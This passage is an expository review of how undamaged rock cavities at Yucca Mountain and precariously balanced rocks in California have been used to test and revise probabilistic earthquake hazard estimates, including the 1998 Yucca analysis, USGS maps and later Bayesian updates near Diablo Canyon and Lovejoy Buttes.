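Earthquake waves distort the rock they pass through. If the distortion were large enough, cracks would spread from one cavity to the next and some cavities would collapse. The project's geologists examined the walls of exploratory tunnels and found no such damage. About 70% of the fractures they mapped had clearly formed as the tuff cooled. They couldn't determine the origin of the rest, but few fractures of any kind cut through cavities.

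To find out how much shaking the cavities could have survived, engineers crushed rock samples up to 29 cm across in the laboratory. The samples failed when distorted by about 0.1% to 0.25%, and computer simulations gave similar results. The engineers then used a model of how the mountain responds to earthquakes to convert these distortions into peak ground velocities. Because the rock's properties were uncertain, they did this for two cases. Damage would begin at about 1.0 to 2.3 m/s if the rock is relatively weak, and at about 1.7 to 4.8 m/s if it is stronger.

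Baker and colleagues tested the 1998 mean hazard curve using the weaker rock. The curve implied a 4.5 in a million chance of damage each year, or about 58 expected episodes of damage in 12.8 million years. The chance of no damage in that time would be about 10⁻²⁵. For the cavities to have a 5% chance of being undamaged, the probabilities across the whole curve would have to be about 19 times lower.

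That tiny probability depends heavily on the assumed strength of the rock. For the stronger rock, Hanks and colleagues found that the hazard would have to fall only by a factor of 2.7. At that strength, the same formula gives the cavities about a 1 in 3,000 chance of surviving under the original curve. The curve fails the test in both cases, but the size of the necessary reduction is much less certain than one might infer from the figure of 10⁻²⁵.

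The calculation also assumes that the hazard has stayed the same for 12.8 million years, but the faults were far more active soon after the tuff formed. According to Stamatakos, one large fault nearby was then slipping almost 100 times as fast as it does today. The cavities have therefore probably survived many more earthquakes than the present-day hazard curve implies, which makes their survival stronger evidence against that curve.

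### Balanced rocks and more frequent shaking

Brune and colleagues have documented about 100 balanced rocks on the mountain's west face. Purvance's team worked out the fragility of nine of them in three dimensions, and Hanks and colleagues compared five with the hazard curve. Some of the five are single boulders and others are stacks, such as Tripod, which is about 1.5 m tall and looks unstable.

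The ages of the five rocks come mainly from chlorine-36 in feldspar. For Matt-cubed, a single boulder, the top surface gave an exposure age of 84,000 years and the bedrock underneath gave 58,000. Hanks and colleagues estimated that the boulder had been fragile for 50,000 to 70,000 years. Desert varnish on the rocks gave much younger ages of 12,000 to 17,000 years, so Hanks and colleagues used 15,000 years as a minimum age for all five.

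The table shows how far the 1998 mean hazard would have to fall to give each rock a 5% chance of survival. The last column shows the effect of using the minimum age, by reducing the published factors in proportion to age.

| Rock | Estimated fragility age | Reduction needed | Reduction needed at 15,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nichole | at least 180,000–200,000 years | 35–39-fold | 2.9-fold |
| Matt-cubed | 50,000–70,000 years | 21–30-fold | 6.4-fold |
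| Tripod | 60,000–75,000 years | 22–27-fold | 5.4-fold |
| Whitney | at least 60,000–75,000 years | 12–15-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Len | 63,000–77,000 years | 5.4–6.6-fold | 1.3-fold |

The original report prints Whitney's factor as "15-Dec", evidently because a spreadsheet turned 12–15 into a date.

With the older ages, every rock is strongly inconsistent with the mean curve. Len requires the smallest reduction in the curve, but even it would have had only about a 1 in 10 million chance of surviving if the curve were correct. With the minimum age, the inconsistency is much weaker for every rock and almost disappears for Len. The true ages probably lie in between, because erosion has continued to weaken the rocks since their surfaces were first exposed.

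Baker and colleagues' four histories for Matt-cubed cover this range of possibilities. In the two gradual histories, the rock was in little danger until about 100,000 years ago, and it changed little after the climate became warmer and drier 15,000 years ago. The limit on the hazard is below the 1998 mean curve in all four cases, even if the rock has been fragile for only 15,000 years.

The rocks and cavities test different parts of the hazard curve. The rocks provide evidence about peak velocities of 10 to 30 cm/s, at rates between about 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 100,000 per year, and the cavities about velocities roughly ten times as high, at rates about a hundred times lower. The rocks therefore suggest that the 1998 analysis overestimated the hazard even for shaking that matters to ordinary engineering, which neither the physical limit nor the cavities could have shown.

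### Did the rocks survive a known earthquake?

The largest earthquake in the mountain's geological record happened about 77,000 years ago, when three faults slipped by a combined 2.7 m. Its magnitude was probably about 6.7. Purvance's team tested their nine computer models in several simulations of it. The simulation with 2.7 m of slip and a rupture that traveled slower than shear waves toppled five of the nine, including Nichole and Matt-cubed.

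Most of the rocks were probably not yet fragile at the time, so their survival can't test these simulations. Hanks and colleagues thought only two, Nichole and Doozy, had probably been precarious for long enough. Doozy looks like the least stable rock on the west face, but it has rotated at some point and nobody has calculated its fragility.

Nichole's survival therefore suggests that at least one of the simulations produced shaking that was too strong. The simulations were two-dimensional, which typically exaggerates velocities by about half, so the excess may be due more to the modelling than to the earthquake. The general hazard test is more persuasive because it includes all the earthquakes thought possible.

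### What nuclear explosions did to similar cliffs

The United States tested nuclear weapons underground at Pahute Mesa, about 50 km north of Yucca Mountain. Near the explosions, the ground reached accelerations of 5 to 10 g and velocities of 5 to 10 m/s. These are similar to the 1998 mean values for rates between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million per year, so the mesa shows what such shaking does to cliffs of volcanic rock.

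In 1968, Boxcar, the first U.S. underground megaton test, left a crater about 300 m across. It also shattered a bluff about 1.5 km away, throwing down boulders about 5 m in diameter. Another explosion, Rickey, instantly knocked 2 to 4 m off the face of a ridge. Ordinary erosion at Yucca Mountain would take 200,000 to 400,000 years to remove that much.

Boulders last for hundreds of thousands of years on the slopes below Yucca Mountain, so if similar shaking had occurred there in that time, the slopes should be littered with them. But when Susan Buckingham and John Whitney measured the volume of boulders and rubble, they could account for only 47% of what ordinary erosion should have produced in 100,000 years. Some boulders may have broken up or been buried by sediment, but violent shaking would have left more than erosion alone produces.

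Hanks and colleagues concluded that velocities like those at Pahute Mesa had not occurred at Yucca Mountain for at least 250,000 years, and perhaps 500,000. The comparison is approximate because explosions produce a different mix of waves from earthquakes. It is also a weak test of the 1998 curve, because if such shaking occurred once in a million years on average, there would be about a 60% chance of none in 500,000 years. Only the cavities are old enough to test the curve at those velocities.

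### Why was the 1998 estimate so high?

Baker and colleagues think the most likely explanation is the ground-motion models available in 1998. At the time, researchers had relatively few recordings made close to large earthquakes. Japan then greatly expanded its network of instruments, and large earthquakes in Turkey, Taiwan, California and Alaska between 1999 and 2002 added many more records. Newer models fitted to these data predict weaker shaking on average, with less spread.

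Hanks and colleagues tried two simplified hazard calculations to see how much difference this made. The first, used above to illustrate cut-offs, assumes one earthquake of at least magnitude 6.3 on the main faults every 30,000 years, and takes its distribution of shaking from 125 recordings made within 15 km of similar earthquakes. At a rate of 1 in 100 million per year, it gives a peak velocity of about 1.4 m/s at the tunnels, compared with about 11 m/s from the 1998 mean curve.

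That comparison exaggerates the difference because the simplified model leaves out the experts' uncertainty about which models are right. The simplified model should be compared with the 1998 median curve instead, but it falls well below that curve too.

The second calculation is better evidence about the cause because it keeps a fairly typical description of the faults from the 1998 analysis and replaces only the ground-motion models. The result is again well below the 1998 median, so the older ground-motion models probably caused much of the excess. At the higher rates, the results differ mainly because the new models predict weaker shaking on average. At the lowest rates, the wide spread in some of the 1998 models also contributes a great deal to the difference.

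Stamatakos attributes part of that spread to the ergodic assumption. With more recordings, modellers could begin to separate differences between places from differences between earthquakes.

The fragile features are much easier to reconcile with the 5th and 15th percentile hazard curves from the 1998 analysis than with its mean curve, which was far higher. Some branches of the experts' logic tree therefore gave a believable hazard, so the features don't contradict the whole analysis.

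### What the project and the regulator did

The project began using the cavities before the research programme had finished. In a 2005 study, it treated the velocities that would have damaged the cavities as an upper bound on horizontal shaking at the tunnels, and lowered its hazard curve accordingly. The evidence didn't justify this bound, because undamaged cavities can't show that stronger shaking is impossible. Shaking with a rate of 1 in 100 million per year would have about an 88% chance of not occurring in 12.8 million years.

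*Supplemental Earthquake Ground Motion Input* acknowledges that the cavities are evidence only of what has not happened. The project therefore added a second method, based on the largest plausible stress drop (the amount by which an earthquake reduces the stress on its fault). A larger stress drop produces stronger high-frequency shaking. Silva estimated that reproducing the 1998 values for the rarest shaking would require a stress drop of about 2,500 bars, compared with typical values of around 40 to 50 bars for earthquakes in the western United States.

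In 2007 the project asked Silva and three other seismologists, Gail Atkinson, David Boore and Arthur McGarr, for their views on an extreme value. They disagreed considerably. McGarr relied on laboratory experiments with sliding rock and favoured 150 to 407 bars, while Boore preferred 413 to 930 bars.

Atkinson first said that stress drop probably had a limit but that nobody could yet defend a number. She later derived a figure of 440 bars from the regulations, which did not require the project to consider events with a rate below 1 in 100 million per year. If a suitable earthquake occurs near the repository about once in 10,000 years, a stress drop with a 1 in 10,000 chance in each earthquake has that combined rate. Her figure is therefore a regulatory cutoff rather than a physical limit.

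The project chose a distribution centred on 400 bars. It stressed that it did not mean this as a cap on ground motion, but the method still lowered the hazard curve more than the cavities did. The project mentioned the balanced rocks as a sign that the 1998 analysis erred on the high side, but didn't use them in either adjustment.

The Department of Energy gave the lowered curves to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in an update to its licence application, which the commission's staff were reviewing. Stamatakos, who works for a research centre that advised the commission, concluded that the original curve was conservative at rates below about 1 in a million per year. Hanks and colleagues argued that it was also significantly too high at rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 per year. The balanced rocks are the main geological evidence for this range, which matters for the surface buildings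 where workers would have handled the waste.

Nobody has used these findings in a full new hazard analysis for the mountain. Hanks and colleagues finished their report in 2013, when no one was planning such an analysis, and described the repository's future as bleak.

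## Do balanced rocks contradict the hazard maps of southern California?

Yucca Mountain is a single site where large earthquakes are rare. In southern California, major faults rupture every few hundred years, so a rock that has been fragile for 10,000 years has been through dozens of large earthquakes. The hazard estimates there also affect far more people, because building codes use the US Geological Survey's maps. The rocks are mostly consistent with the maps' estimates of shaking that occurs every few centuries, but near several major faults they conflict with the estimates for shaking that occurs every few thousand years. It is harder to work out which part of the calculation is wrong than it was at Yucca Mountain.

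### The Mojave Desert

In the 1996 survey, Brune worked mostly from roads with binoculars, occasionally going on foot, and documented four zones of precarious rocks and seven of somewhat sturdier ones. Widespread varnish suggested that many of the 50 or more rocks near Victorville had stood in place for thousands of years. As in the searches with Whitney, Brune found no such zones near where large historic earthquakes had released the most energy (within 15 km in this survey).

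Brune described the comparison with published hazard maps as "encouraging". Anderson and Brune were later less favourable. Three sets of maps from 1995 and 1996, including the USGS's, put peak accelerations near the major faults at about 1.2 to 1.6 g for a return period of 2,475 years. The distribution of balanced rocks did not fit such high values, but it fitted Wesnousky's 1986 maps reasonably well.

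For the Mojave, the main difference was that Wesnousky's 1986 maps used only the average shaking for each earthquake, while the newer maps included the scatter around that average. This doesn't make the 1986 maps better, because shaking does vary between earthquakes and standing rocks are consistent with any map that puts the hazard low enough.

According to Brune (2008), the acceleration needed to topple the most fragile Mojave rocks falls from about 0.4 g at 15 km from the San Andreas to about 0.25 g at 30 km. This pattern is expected if shaking weakens with distance from the fault and has already toppled the less stable rocks closer in. Anooshehpoor, Brune and Zeng (2004), in *Methodology for Obtaining Constraints on Ground Motion from Precariously Balanced Rocks*, estimated that peak acceleration 15 km from the fault did not exceed about 0.5 g if the shaking was mostly high-frequency,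 or about 0.4 g if it resembled the 1999 Izmit earthquake in Turkey, which had longer pulses of acceleration.

These limits are close to the average acceleration that ground-motion models of the time predicted for a magnitude 8 earthquake at that distance. If the rocks are about 10,000 years old, they have survived roughly 50 large earthquakes, about half of which should have shaken the ground harder than that average. *Assessment of the Site Conditions of Precariously Balanced Rocks* (Stirling, Anooshehpoor and colleagues, 2002) found that site conditions, such as unusually firm ground, did not appear to explain the rocks' survival.

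Another possibility is that the rocks are sturdier than they look. *Precarious-Rock Constraints on Ground Motion from Historic and Recent Earthquakes* (Brune, 2002) describes a test of this. In 1999, the magnitude 7.1 Hector Mine earthquake toppled rocks at Granite Pass in the eastern Mojave that Brune had documented three years earlier. A nearby instrument recorded about 0.2 g, consistent with the toppling accelerations he had published before the earthquake. The nearest section of the fault had not ruptured for more than 10,000 years, which was also consistent with the rocks' estimated ages. This was an approximate check based on only one earthquake.

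### A band of rocks between two faults

The Elsinore and San Jacinto faults run roughly parallel, about 35 km apart, south-east from Riverside. Brune, Anooshehpoor and Purvance (2006), in *Band of Precariously Balanced Rocks Between the Elsinore and San Jacinto, California*, describe a narrow band of balanced rocks midway between them. Science News' *Shaken but Not Stirred* reports that the band measures 5 km by 120 km and contains at least 60 precarious formations, all at least 14 km from the nearest fault. The rocks' position suggests that earthquakes on each fault have toppled any balanced rocks that stood closer to it.

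The team analysed about a dozen of the rocks and estimated that they would topple at 0.32 ± 0.10 g. That is roughly the median shaking that models predicted there for a magnitude 7 earthquake, somewhat less than the shaking one standard deviation above the median, and much less than the 2,475-year values on the hazard maps.

Science News reports that, according to the hazard estimates, shaking strong enough to topple the rocks should occur about once in 2,500 years. At that rate, a rock that had been fragile for 10,000 years would have about a 2% chance of still standing. The maps imply an even lower chance, because their 2,475-year values are well above 0.32 g, so shaking of 0.32 g must occur more often than once in 2,475 years.

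The weak point in the argument is the rocks' age, which the team gave only as apparently thousands of years. If shaking strong enough to topple a rock occurs once every 2,500 years on average, a rock that has been fragile for less than about 7,500 years has more than a 5% chance of still standing, so its survival does not contradict the maps.

Science News also concludes that no recent earthquake on the nearby faults has exceeded magnitude 7. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the rocks only put an upper limit on past shaking at their own sites. A larger earthquake could have shaken those sites too weakly to topple them.

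### Where rocks and maps agree

The American Scientist article says the rocks initially seemed consistent with hazard assessments for the past few centuries. A mismatch appeared when Brune's team considered periods as long as the rocks' ages.

The rocks are also consistent with a detailed simulation of a single large earthquake. Purvance, Anooshehpoor and Brune (2007), in *Validation of a Petascale Cyberfacility for Physics-based Seismic Hazard Analysis*, used ShakeOut, a simulated magnitude 7.8 earthquake on the southernmost San Andreas that emergency planners planned to use in a large exercise. They calculated the chance that the earthquake would topple balanced rocks at each of 20 sites and found that it was above 50% at only two. They concluded that the simulated shaking was not unrealistically strong.

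That test is fairly easy to pass because the rocks had to survive only one earthquake. A rock with a 20% chance of toppling in each earthquake like ShakeOut would probably survive one but would almost certainly topple in a series of fifty.

A fuller test combines the rock's fragility with how often each level of shaking occurs. O'Connell and colleagues published a probabilistic assessment of the Mojave rocks in 2007. Purvance, Brune and colleagues (2008) examined the question for southern California in *Consistency of Precariously Balanced Rocks with Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Estimates*. Their co-author Norman Abrahamson had helped develop a ground-motion model used in the USGS maps.

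SCEC's *Spatially Extensive Evaluation of the UCERF3-Based 2014 National Seismic Hazard Map* (2017) describes a much broader comparison covering more than 300 rocks across southern California. The researchers estimated each rock's toppling acceleration as 1.3 times its quasi-static value and compared it with the 2014 national map at two return periods.

The rocks were generally consistent with the map for a 475-year return period. Some lopsided rocks would topple at less than the mapped acceleration if the ground pushed them one way, but only seven would topple in both directions. Many tens of rocks were inconsistent with the 2,475-year map. These rocks stood near the San Andreas, San Jacinto, Elsinore and Pinto Mountain faults, and the researchers thought there were too many to dismiss as errors in the data.

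Agreement between the rocks and the 475-year map is only weak evidence that the map is accurate. If shaking certain to topple a rock came once every 475 years on average, the rock would have less than a one in a billion chance of standing for 10,000 years. Many such rocks would exist only if the map were badly wrong. The 2,475-year comparison is a stricter test, but it is fair only for rocks that have been fragile for at least about 7,400 years.

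The SCEC researchers acknowledged that the mismatch could arise if most of the rocks had become precarious recently. They thought it more likely that shaking varies less from one earthquake to the next than the map assumes. That would explain why the mismatch grows with the return period, since estimates of rarer shaking depend more on the upper tail of the distribution.

But recently exposed rocks would produce the same pattern. Few of the rocks have measured ages, so researchers have suggested using pedestal height as a rough substitute, because taller pedestals take longer to emerge. According to SCEC's *Precariously Balanced Rocks Project*, rocks on pedestals taller than 50 cm are more consistent with ground-motion models, which suggests that recently exposed rocks account for part of the mismatch.

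Rocks at the same site can also give different results. *3-D Reconstructions and Numerical Simulations of Precarious Rocks in Southern California* covers six rocks within about 4,000 square metres near Jacumba. Roughly half suggested that the calculated hazard was too high. The others may be sturdier, so they don't contradict this.

### Thirty-six rocks that should have fallen

The rocks whose survival is hardest to explain stand in the western San Bernardino Mountains, where the San Andreas and San Jacinto faults run close together. Grant Ludwig presented the problem at a seismology meeting in 2012, but had no good explanation at the time. Live Science's *Mysterious Balancing Rocks Resist Quakes' Shakes* reports that some of the rocks were only 7 km from the San Andreas and that she could rock some of them by hand.

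Three years later, Grant Ludwig, Brune and colleagues proposed one in *Reconciling precariously balanced rocks with large earthquakes on the San Andreas fault* (2015). They studied 36 rocks near Silverwood Lake and Grass Valley, 7 to 10 km from the San Andreas or San Jacinto fault (Seismological Society of America, *Precariously balanced rocks suggest San Jacinto, San Andreas may have ruptured together*, 2015). Morton reports beryllium-10 exposure ages of 10,000 to 18,000 years for most of the rocks (*Balanced boulders in earthquake country highlight interconnected faults*, 2015). In that time, 50 to 100 large earthquakes should have shaken the area.

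The team estimated the rocks' fragility from their shapes, from pulling tests and from models on shake tables. They then compared it with the shaking in three USGS scenarios:

- a magnitude 7.8 rupture of the southern San Andreas
- a magnitude 7.4 earthquake on the San Andreas near San Bernardino
- the 1857 Fort Tejon earthquake, with a magnitude of 7.9

These scenarios and the national hazard maps implied that the rocks should have toppled long ago.

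The Fort Tejon scenario is especially useful because that earthquake happened. If the scenario predicts that a standing rock should have fallen, the conflict cannot arise because the maps overestimate how often such earthquakes occur. The rock's exact age hardly matters, as long as it was already precarious in 1857. The error must be in the calculated shaking or in the rock's estimated fragility.

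Grant Ludwig's team proposed that the San Andreas and San Jacinto faults interact. A rupture might start on the San Andreas, for example, and jump to the San Jacinto near Cajon Pass. Julian Lozos, a co-author, told Live Science (*Why 10,000-Year-Old Gravity-Defying Rocks Haven't Toppled*) that the jump absorbs energy, leaving less for the second fault. Lozos added that shaking is stronger in the direction a rupture travels. The rocks may have survived partly because no very energetic rupture has run through that spot.

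The press release says that only interactions between the faults could have preserved the rocks, but the paper is more cautious. It says rocks, trenches and historical damage reports cannot identify a unique pattern of rupture, though together they can show which patterns are most likely. It calls complex ruptures and weak shaking "viable characteristics" of the fault system.

Occasional joint ruptures would not explain the rocks' survival. For a rock to have at least a 5% chance of surviving 50 similar earthquakes, each must have no more than about a 6% chance of toppling it, or 3% for 100 earthquakes. If an ordinary rupture would almost certainly topple these rocks, as the scenarios suggest, then practically none of the 50 to 100 earthquakes can have been ordinary ruptures. Grant Ludwig said only that the faults had probably ruptured together "sometimes". So either the interaction between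 the faults weakens the shaking in nearly every large earthquake there, or ordinary ruptures shake the site less than the scenarios predict.

Farther south, the San Jacinto fault has a stepover, where it stops and continues on a parallel strand. High Country News reports that Brune had found surprisingly fragile rocks around the stepover and concluded that stepovers can keep earthquakes from spreading between segments. In *Broadband Ground Motions from Dynamic Models of Rupture*, Lozos, Olsen and colleagues (2015) simulated earthquakes on the two strands, which are about 4 km apart. In the simulations, the stepover stopped most of the ruptures, and the earthquakes ranged from magnitude 5.4 to 6.9.

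None of the simulated earthquakes had much chance of toppling the nearby rocks, so the rocks could not rule out any of the simulations. The physics in the model and the sizes of historical earthquakes on the fault are better evidence that the stepover acts as a barrier.

If ruptures do jump between the San Andreas and the San Jacinto, the hazard could be lower at the rocks and higher elsewhere. A joint rupture could be larger than a rupture of either fault alone, affect more people, and damage the motorway and other infrastructure running through Cajon Pass. John Anderson, who was not involved in the study, told Morton that a mismatch with one rock is no reason to reject the whole map.

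### Which part of the model is wrong?

A rock's survival can test earthquake rates and predicted shaking only in combination, so many different errors could explain it. Anderson and Brune imagined a site 15 km from a fault that produces only magnitude 8 earthquakes, one every 200 years, with the shaking in each drawn independently from the predicted distribution. A rock there that topples whenever the shaking exceeds 0.4 g has a 40% chance of falling in each earthquake, and about a 6 in a trillion chance of surviving the 50 earthquakes in 10,000 years.

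The table shows how far each assumption would have to change, with the others left as they are, to raise that chance to 5%.

| Assumption | Original value | Value needed |
|---|---|---|
| Median acceleration in each earthquake | 0.36 g | 0.20 g |
| Standard deviation | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Average time between earthquakes | 200 years | about 1,700 years |
| Share of earthquakes that shake the site normally, if the rest are too weak to topple the rock | all | about 1 in 7 |
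| Acceleration that topples the rock | 0.4 g | 0.71 g |
| Rock's fragility age | 10,000 years | about 1,200 years |

Several smaller errors could have the same effect. If the standard deviation were 0.15, for instance, the median would have to fall only to 0.32 g.

The rock alone can't show which of these changes is right, but other evidence makes some of them unlikely. Trenches on the southern San Andreas record ten large earthquakes in a thousand years, which rules out an average interval of 1,700 years there. The Hector Mine earthquake makes it less likely that the toppling estimates are wrong by nearly a factor of two. Researchers can check the rock's age by dating it.

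It also helps to know which earthquakes contribute most to the calculated hazard at a site. Nearly all of the hazard at Lovejoy Buttes, where Brune had estimated that an acceleration of about 0.4 g would topple one rock, comes from the San Andreas fault. Trenches provide a good record of how often that fault ruptures, so Anderson and Brune suspected that the predicted shaking was wrong, rather than the rupture rate.

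At other sites, much of the hazard comes from background earthquakes, which modellers add to allow for faults that nobody has found. The 1994 Northridge earthquake, for example, occurred on a previously unknown fault. Brune, Biasi and colleagues (2010), in *Assumed Background Seismicity as a Partial Explanation for Discrepancies*, examined the 2008 California maps, whose underlying model placed random earthquakes of magnitude 6.5 to 7 within 20 km of balanced rocks, and often within 5 km. At some sites, these earthquakes accounted for at least half of the hazard at the 2,475-year level.

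Brune and Biasi's team argued that many of these sites have well-exposed rock and no mapped fault nearby that could produce such an earthquake. They added that most, if not all, of the earthquakes cited to justify the background rate happened in areas with known active faults. At sites with no such fault nearby, the balanced rocks could be evidence against the assumed earthquake rate even if the ground-motion model is correct.

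Researchers can therefore choose rocks to suit the question. Because fast-moving faults rupture often, SCEC's rock project uses rocks near them to test how much shaking varies between earthquakes. Rocks near slow faults are more useful for setting limits on the size and frequency of earthquakes, and rocks far from any known fault are used to test the background rate of earthquakes.

An error in the ground-motion model should affect rocks at similar distances from many faults, whereas an unusual interaction at Cajon Pass should affect only rocks nearby. The 2017 comparison found mismatches along four faults, which suggests a more general cause than the joint ruptures proposed for the San Bernardino rocks. Joint ruptures could still be an additional reason those 36 rocks survived.

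Modellers can also change one part of the calculation at a time. In their study of 20 rocks, Rood and colleagues tested several ground-motion models with the same model of earthquake sources, so any difference in the rocks' chances of survival comes from the ground-motion models. But if every ground-motion model fails, the error may be in the earthquake rates they share.

New measurements could distinguish between the explanations more directly. Anderson suggested putting more instruments around the San Bernardino rocks to compare ground-motion models with recordings. Recordings of even small earthquakes could show whether waves from the two faults are consistently weaker than expected when they reach the rocks. To test the joint-rupture proposal, geologists can dig trenches on both faults and look for evidence of earthquakes of the same age. Matching dates would support the proposal but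 not prove it, because dating usually can't distinguish one joint rupture from two earthquakes a few years apart.

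## How far have balanced rocks changed hazard estimates since 2020?

Since 2020, researchers have used balanced rocks to recalculate hazard curves as well as to check them. For a return period of 10,000 years, which engineers use for large dams and some other critical structures, the recalculated shaking was 27% lower at a site in central California and 65% lower at one near Los Angeles. In the eastern United States, the rocks have mostly been consistent with the existing model. Balanced rocks have also helped set the shaking that New Zealand's largest concrete dam must withstand, but the US national hazard model still doesn't use them.

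### Seven rocks near a nuclear plant

Double Rock is a pair of chert outcrops on the coast of central California, close to San Luis Obispo and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant. The outcrops are former sea stacks on shore platforms about 80,000 and 125,000 years old. Most of the earthquake hazard comes from the Hosgri fault, which is offshore, about 6 km away. The plant is about as far from the fault and stands on similar ground, so rocks at Double Rock can be used to test estimates of much the same hazard.

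That hazard was very uncertain. The logic tree for the plant includes slip rates for the Hosgri fault from 0.6 to 3.1 mm a year. Over 21,000 years, the fault would slip 13 m at the lowest rate and 65 m at the highest. If each large earthquake accounts for about 2 m of slip, that is between 6 and more than 30 earthquakes. The ground-motion models also differ. For a magnitude 7 earthquake 5 km away, their median peak accelerations range from 0.27 to 0.50 g, and there are few recordings from the area to test them against.

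The chert breaks along steep layers and joints into blocks that average 2.6 m high, 2.1 m wide and only 0.7 m deep. Some blocks fall away, while others remain standing, detached from the rock behind them. These can topple only outwards because the outcrop supports them from behind. For their 2020 study, Rood and colleagues searched both outcrops and chose the seven blocks they could measure and date most reliably.

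The team obtained 31 exposure ages from surfaces around the seven rocks. Each age is the time since a block that had covered the surface fell away. The ages range from 17,000 to 95,000 years. The six youngest cluster around an average of 21,000 ± 2,400 years, which they used as the fragility age of all seven rocks.

All the sampled surfaces were exposed at least about 17,000 years ago. The climate became warmer and drier around that time, which may have slowed erosion. Rood and colleagues reasoned that chert resists weathering in any climate, so they thought it more likely that no later earthquake had been strong enough to shake blocks loose, but they described this as speculation.

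If an earthquake did cause the cluster of falls 21,000 years ago, the site had one episode of strong shaking followed by a long quiet period. The survival test covers only the quiet period, so it would somewhat exaggerate the evidence against a high hazard estimate.

### Why the older method made the rocks look too fragile

Earlier studies often used a single toppling threshold for each rock, 1.3 times the acceleration at which it would start rocking. For the seven rocks at Double Rock, these thresholds range from 0.23 to 0.64 g. The most fragile rock, DRW1, weighs about 10 tonnes.

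The 2020 study instead calculated DRW1's chance of toppling for many combinations of peak acceleration and push length. The median toppling level, which accounts for how often each level of shaking occurs, was 0.45 g, almost twice the old threshold. The older formula uses only a rock's shape and ignores its size.

The 0.23 g threshold is below the 90% range for the median (0.27 to 0.74 g), so an analyst who used it could reject hazard curves that are compatible with the rock still standing. This is a reason for caution about the older comparisons in southern California, many of which used the same factor of 1.3.

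The range of 0.27 to 0.74 g is partly an assumption. The team could not do pulling tests on such heavy rocks high on an outcrop, so it had no direct information about the contact between DRW1 and its pedestal. Hidden bumps there would make the rock more fragile than calculated, and sliding would make it less fragile. To allow for such effects, the team assumed a lognormal uncertainty in the median, with one standard deviation either way spanning about 0.33 to 0.61 g.

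### What the rock removed from the hazard model

Rood and colleagues then rejected every hazard curve under which DRW1 would have had less than a 5% chance of surviving for 21,000 years. The table shows the peak accelerations for a return period of 10,000 years before and after this step.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean estimate | 1.02 g | 0.74 g | −27% |
| 5th percentile | 0.47 g | 0.44 g | −6% |
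| 95th percentile | 1.51 g | 0.97 g | −36% |
| Range from 5th to 95th percentile | 1.04 g | 0.53 g | −49% |

Some of the narrowing in the last row comes simply from the lower estimates. Relative to the mean, the range shrank by about 30%.

The team repeated the calculation with three values for the rock's fragility and three for its age. The mean estimate fell in all nine combinations. With the lowest fragility and the youngest age, it fell by 8%, to about 0.94 g. With the highest fragility and the oldest age, it fell by 51%, to about 0.50 g. Most of that difference comes from uncertainty in the fragility, because the age is much better known.

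Two of the study's results also differ in a way that is unexplained. Before testing the curves one by one, the team scaled the mean curve until DRW1 had a 5% chance of survival. The scaled curve fell near the 7th percentile of the original set, which implied that about 93% of the curves were too high. The remaining curves should then mostly give about 0.5 g or less for the 10,000-year return period, but the final 95th percentile is 0.97 g. If the original estimates were lognormally distributed, the final percentiles are what would be expected from removing only about the highest 30%.

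Rood and colleagues explain that the 93% figure assumes that hazard curves don't cross each other, and that testing each curve separately is more accurate. But crossing curves seem unlikely to explain so large a gap. A curve that gives 0.97 g for a return period of 10,000 years implies about two episodes of shaking at least that strong in 21,000 years, and more episodes of weaker shaking that could also topple the rock. The rock has a 5% chance of surviving if the expected number of falls over that time is only three. If the estimate of the rock's fragility is right, the 27% reduction may therefore understate how strongly the rock conflicts with the model.

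### Why the estimate can only go down

The procedure can lower a hazard estimate but never raise it, because it removes only the curves that imply the rock should have fallen, which are those with the most frequent strong shaking. Suppose five equally weighted curves give 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 g for the same return period, which average 0.8 g. If the rock's survival rules out the top two, the average falls to 0.6 g. In practice, analysts average the rates rather than the accelerations, but the estimate still falls.

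If the analysts had missed a major fault and all five curves were too low, the rock would probably rule out none of them, and the estimate would stay too low. Bayesian updating has the same limitation.

Even the 5th percentile at Double Rock fell slightly, because removing the highest curves left the lowest ones as a larger share of the set. The rock provided no evidence for preferring one low curve to another. The range narrowed because high curves were removed, so the narrowing doesn't mean that the lower estimates have passed a severe test.

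### A much larger cut near Los Angeles

Lovejoy Buttes is in the Mojave Desert, 15 km from the San Andreas fault. Many San Andreas earthquakes of about magnitude 7.5 have shaken the site, so researchers on an earlier SCEC project studied how balanced rocks formed there. They compared the site with Granite Pediment, a part of the desert where earthquakes are rare.

In 2024, Rood and colleagues published a test of a hazard model for this section of the fault, using five balanced granite boulders. They collected samples for beryllium-10 dating in 2021 and 2022 and attached coded stickers to the boulders to help build three-dimensional models from photographs. They then used the probability that all five survived to update the weights in the hazard model.

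The mean estimate for a return period of 10,000 years fell by 65%, which would reduce an estimate of 1 g to 0.35 g. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile narrowed by 72%, again mostly because the estimates fell overall. If the team measured the range in units of acceleration, as in the 2020 study, the range shrank by only about a fifth relative to the mean.

News coverage made the result sound broader than it is. In the university's announcement, Cano Bordajandi describes the 65% as a reduction in the shaking from a "once-in-10,000-years earthquake". Live Science's *Balanced boulders on San Andreas fault* applies it to the "Big One", the next great earthquake on the fault. But large earthquakes occur on this section every century or two, and only about 1 in 50 to 1 in 100 of them would exceed the 10,000-year shaking level at this site. The study changes the estimate for that unusually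 strong shaking, and the estimate for a typical large earthquake could change by a different amount.

The result also applies directly only to bedrock at Lovejoy Buttes. Much of Los Angeles stands on soft sediment that shakes harder, and other faults run beneath the city. The result matters for Los Angeles because the same San Andreas models contribute to hazard estimates there, but it doesn't justify reducing those estimates by 65%.

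### Does the result discredit the model?

Rood and colleagues concluded that the 65% mismatch was "striking evidence" for re-evaluating both the earthquake sources and the ground-motion models used for the southern San Andreas. Anna Rood, the lead author, told Cano Bordajandi that the lower hazard might comfort residents but that the size of the mismatch raised important questions about how well seismologists understand earthquakes.

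This is a sensible reading, because updating can only move weight between branches already in the logic tree. For the mean estimate to fall by about two-thirds, branches that the experts had given little weight must have gained much more. Either the experts badly misjudged which branches were likely, or the tree lacks a model that fits both the rocks and the other evidence.

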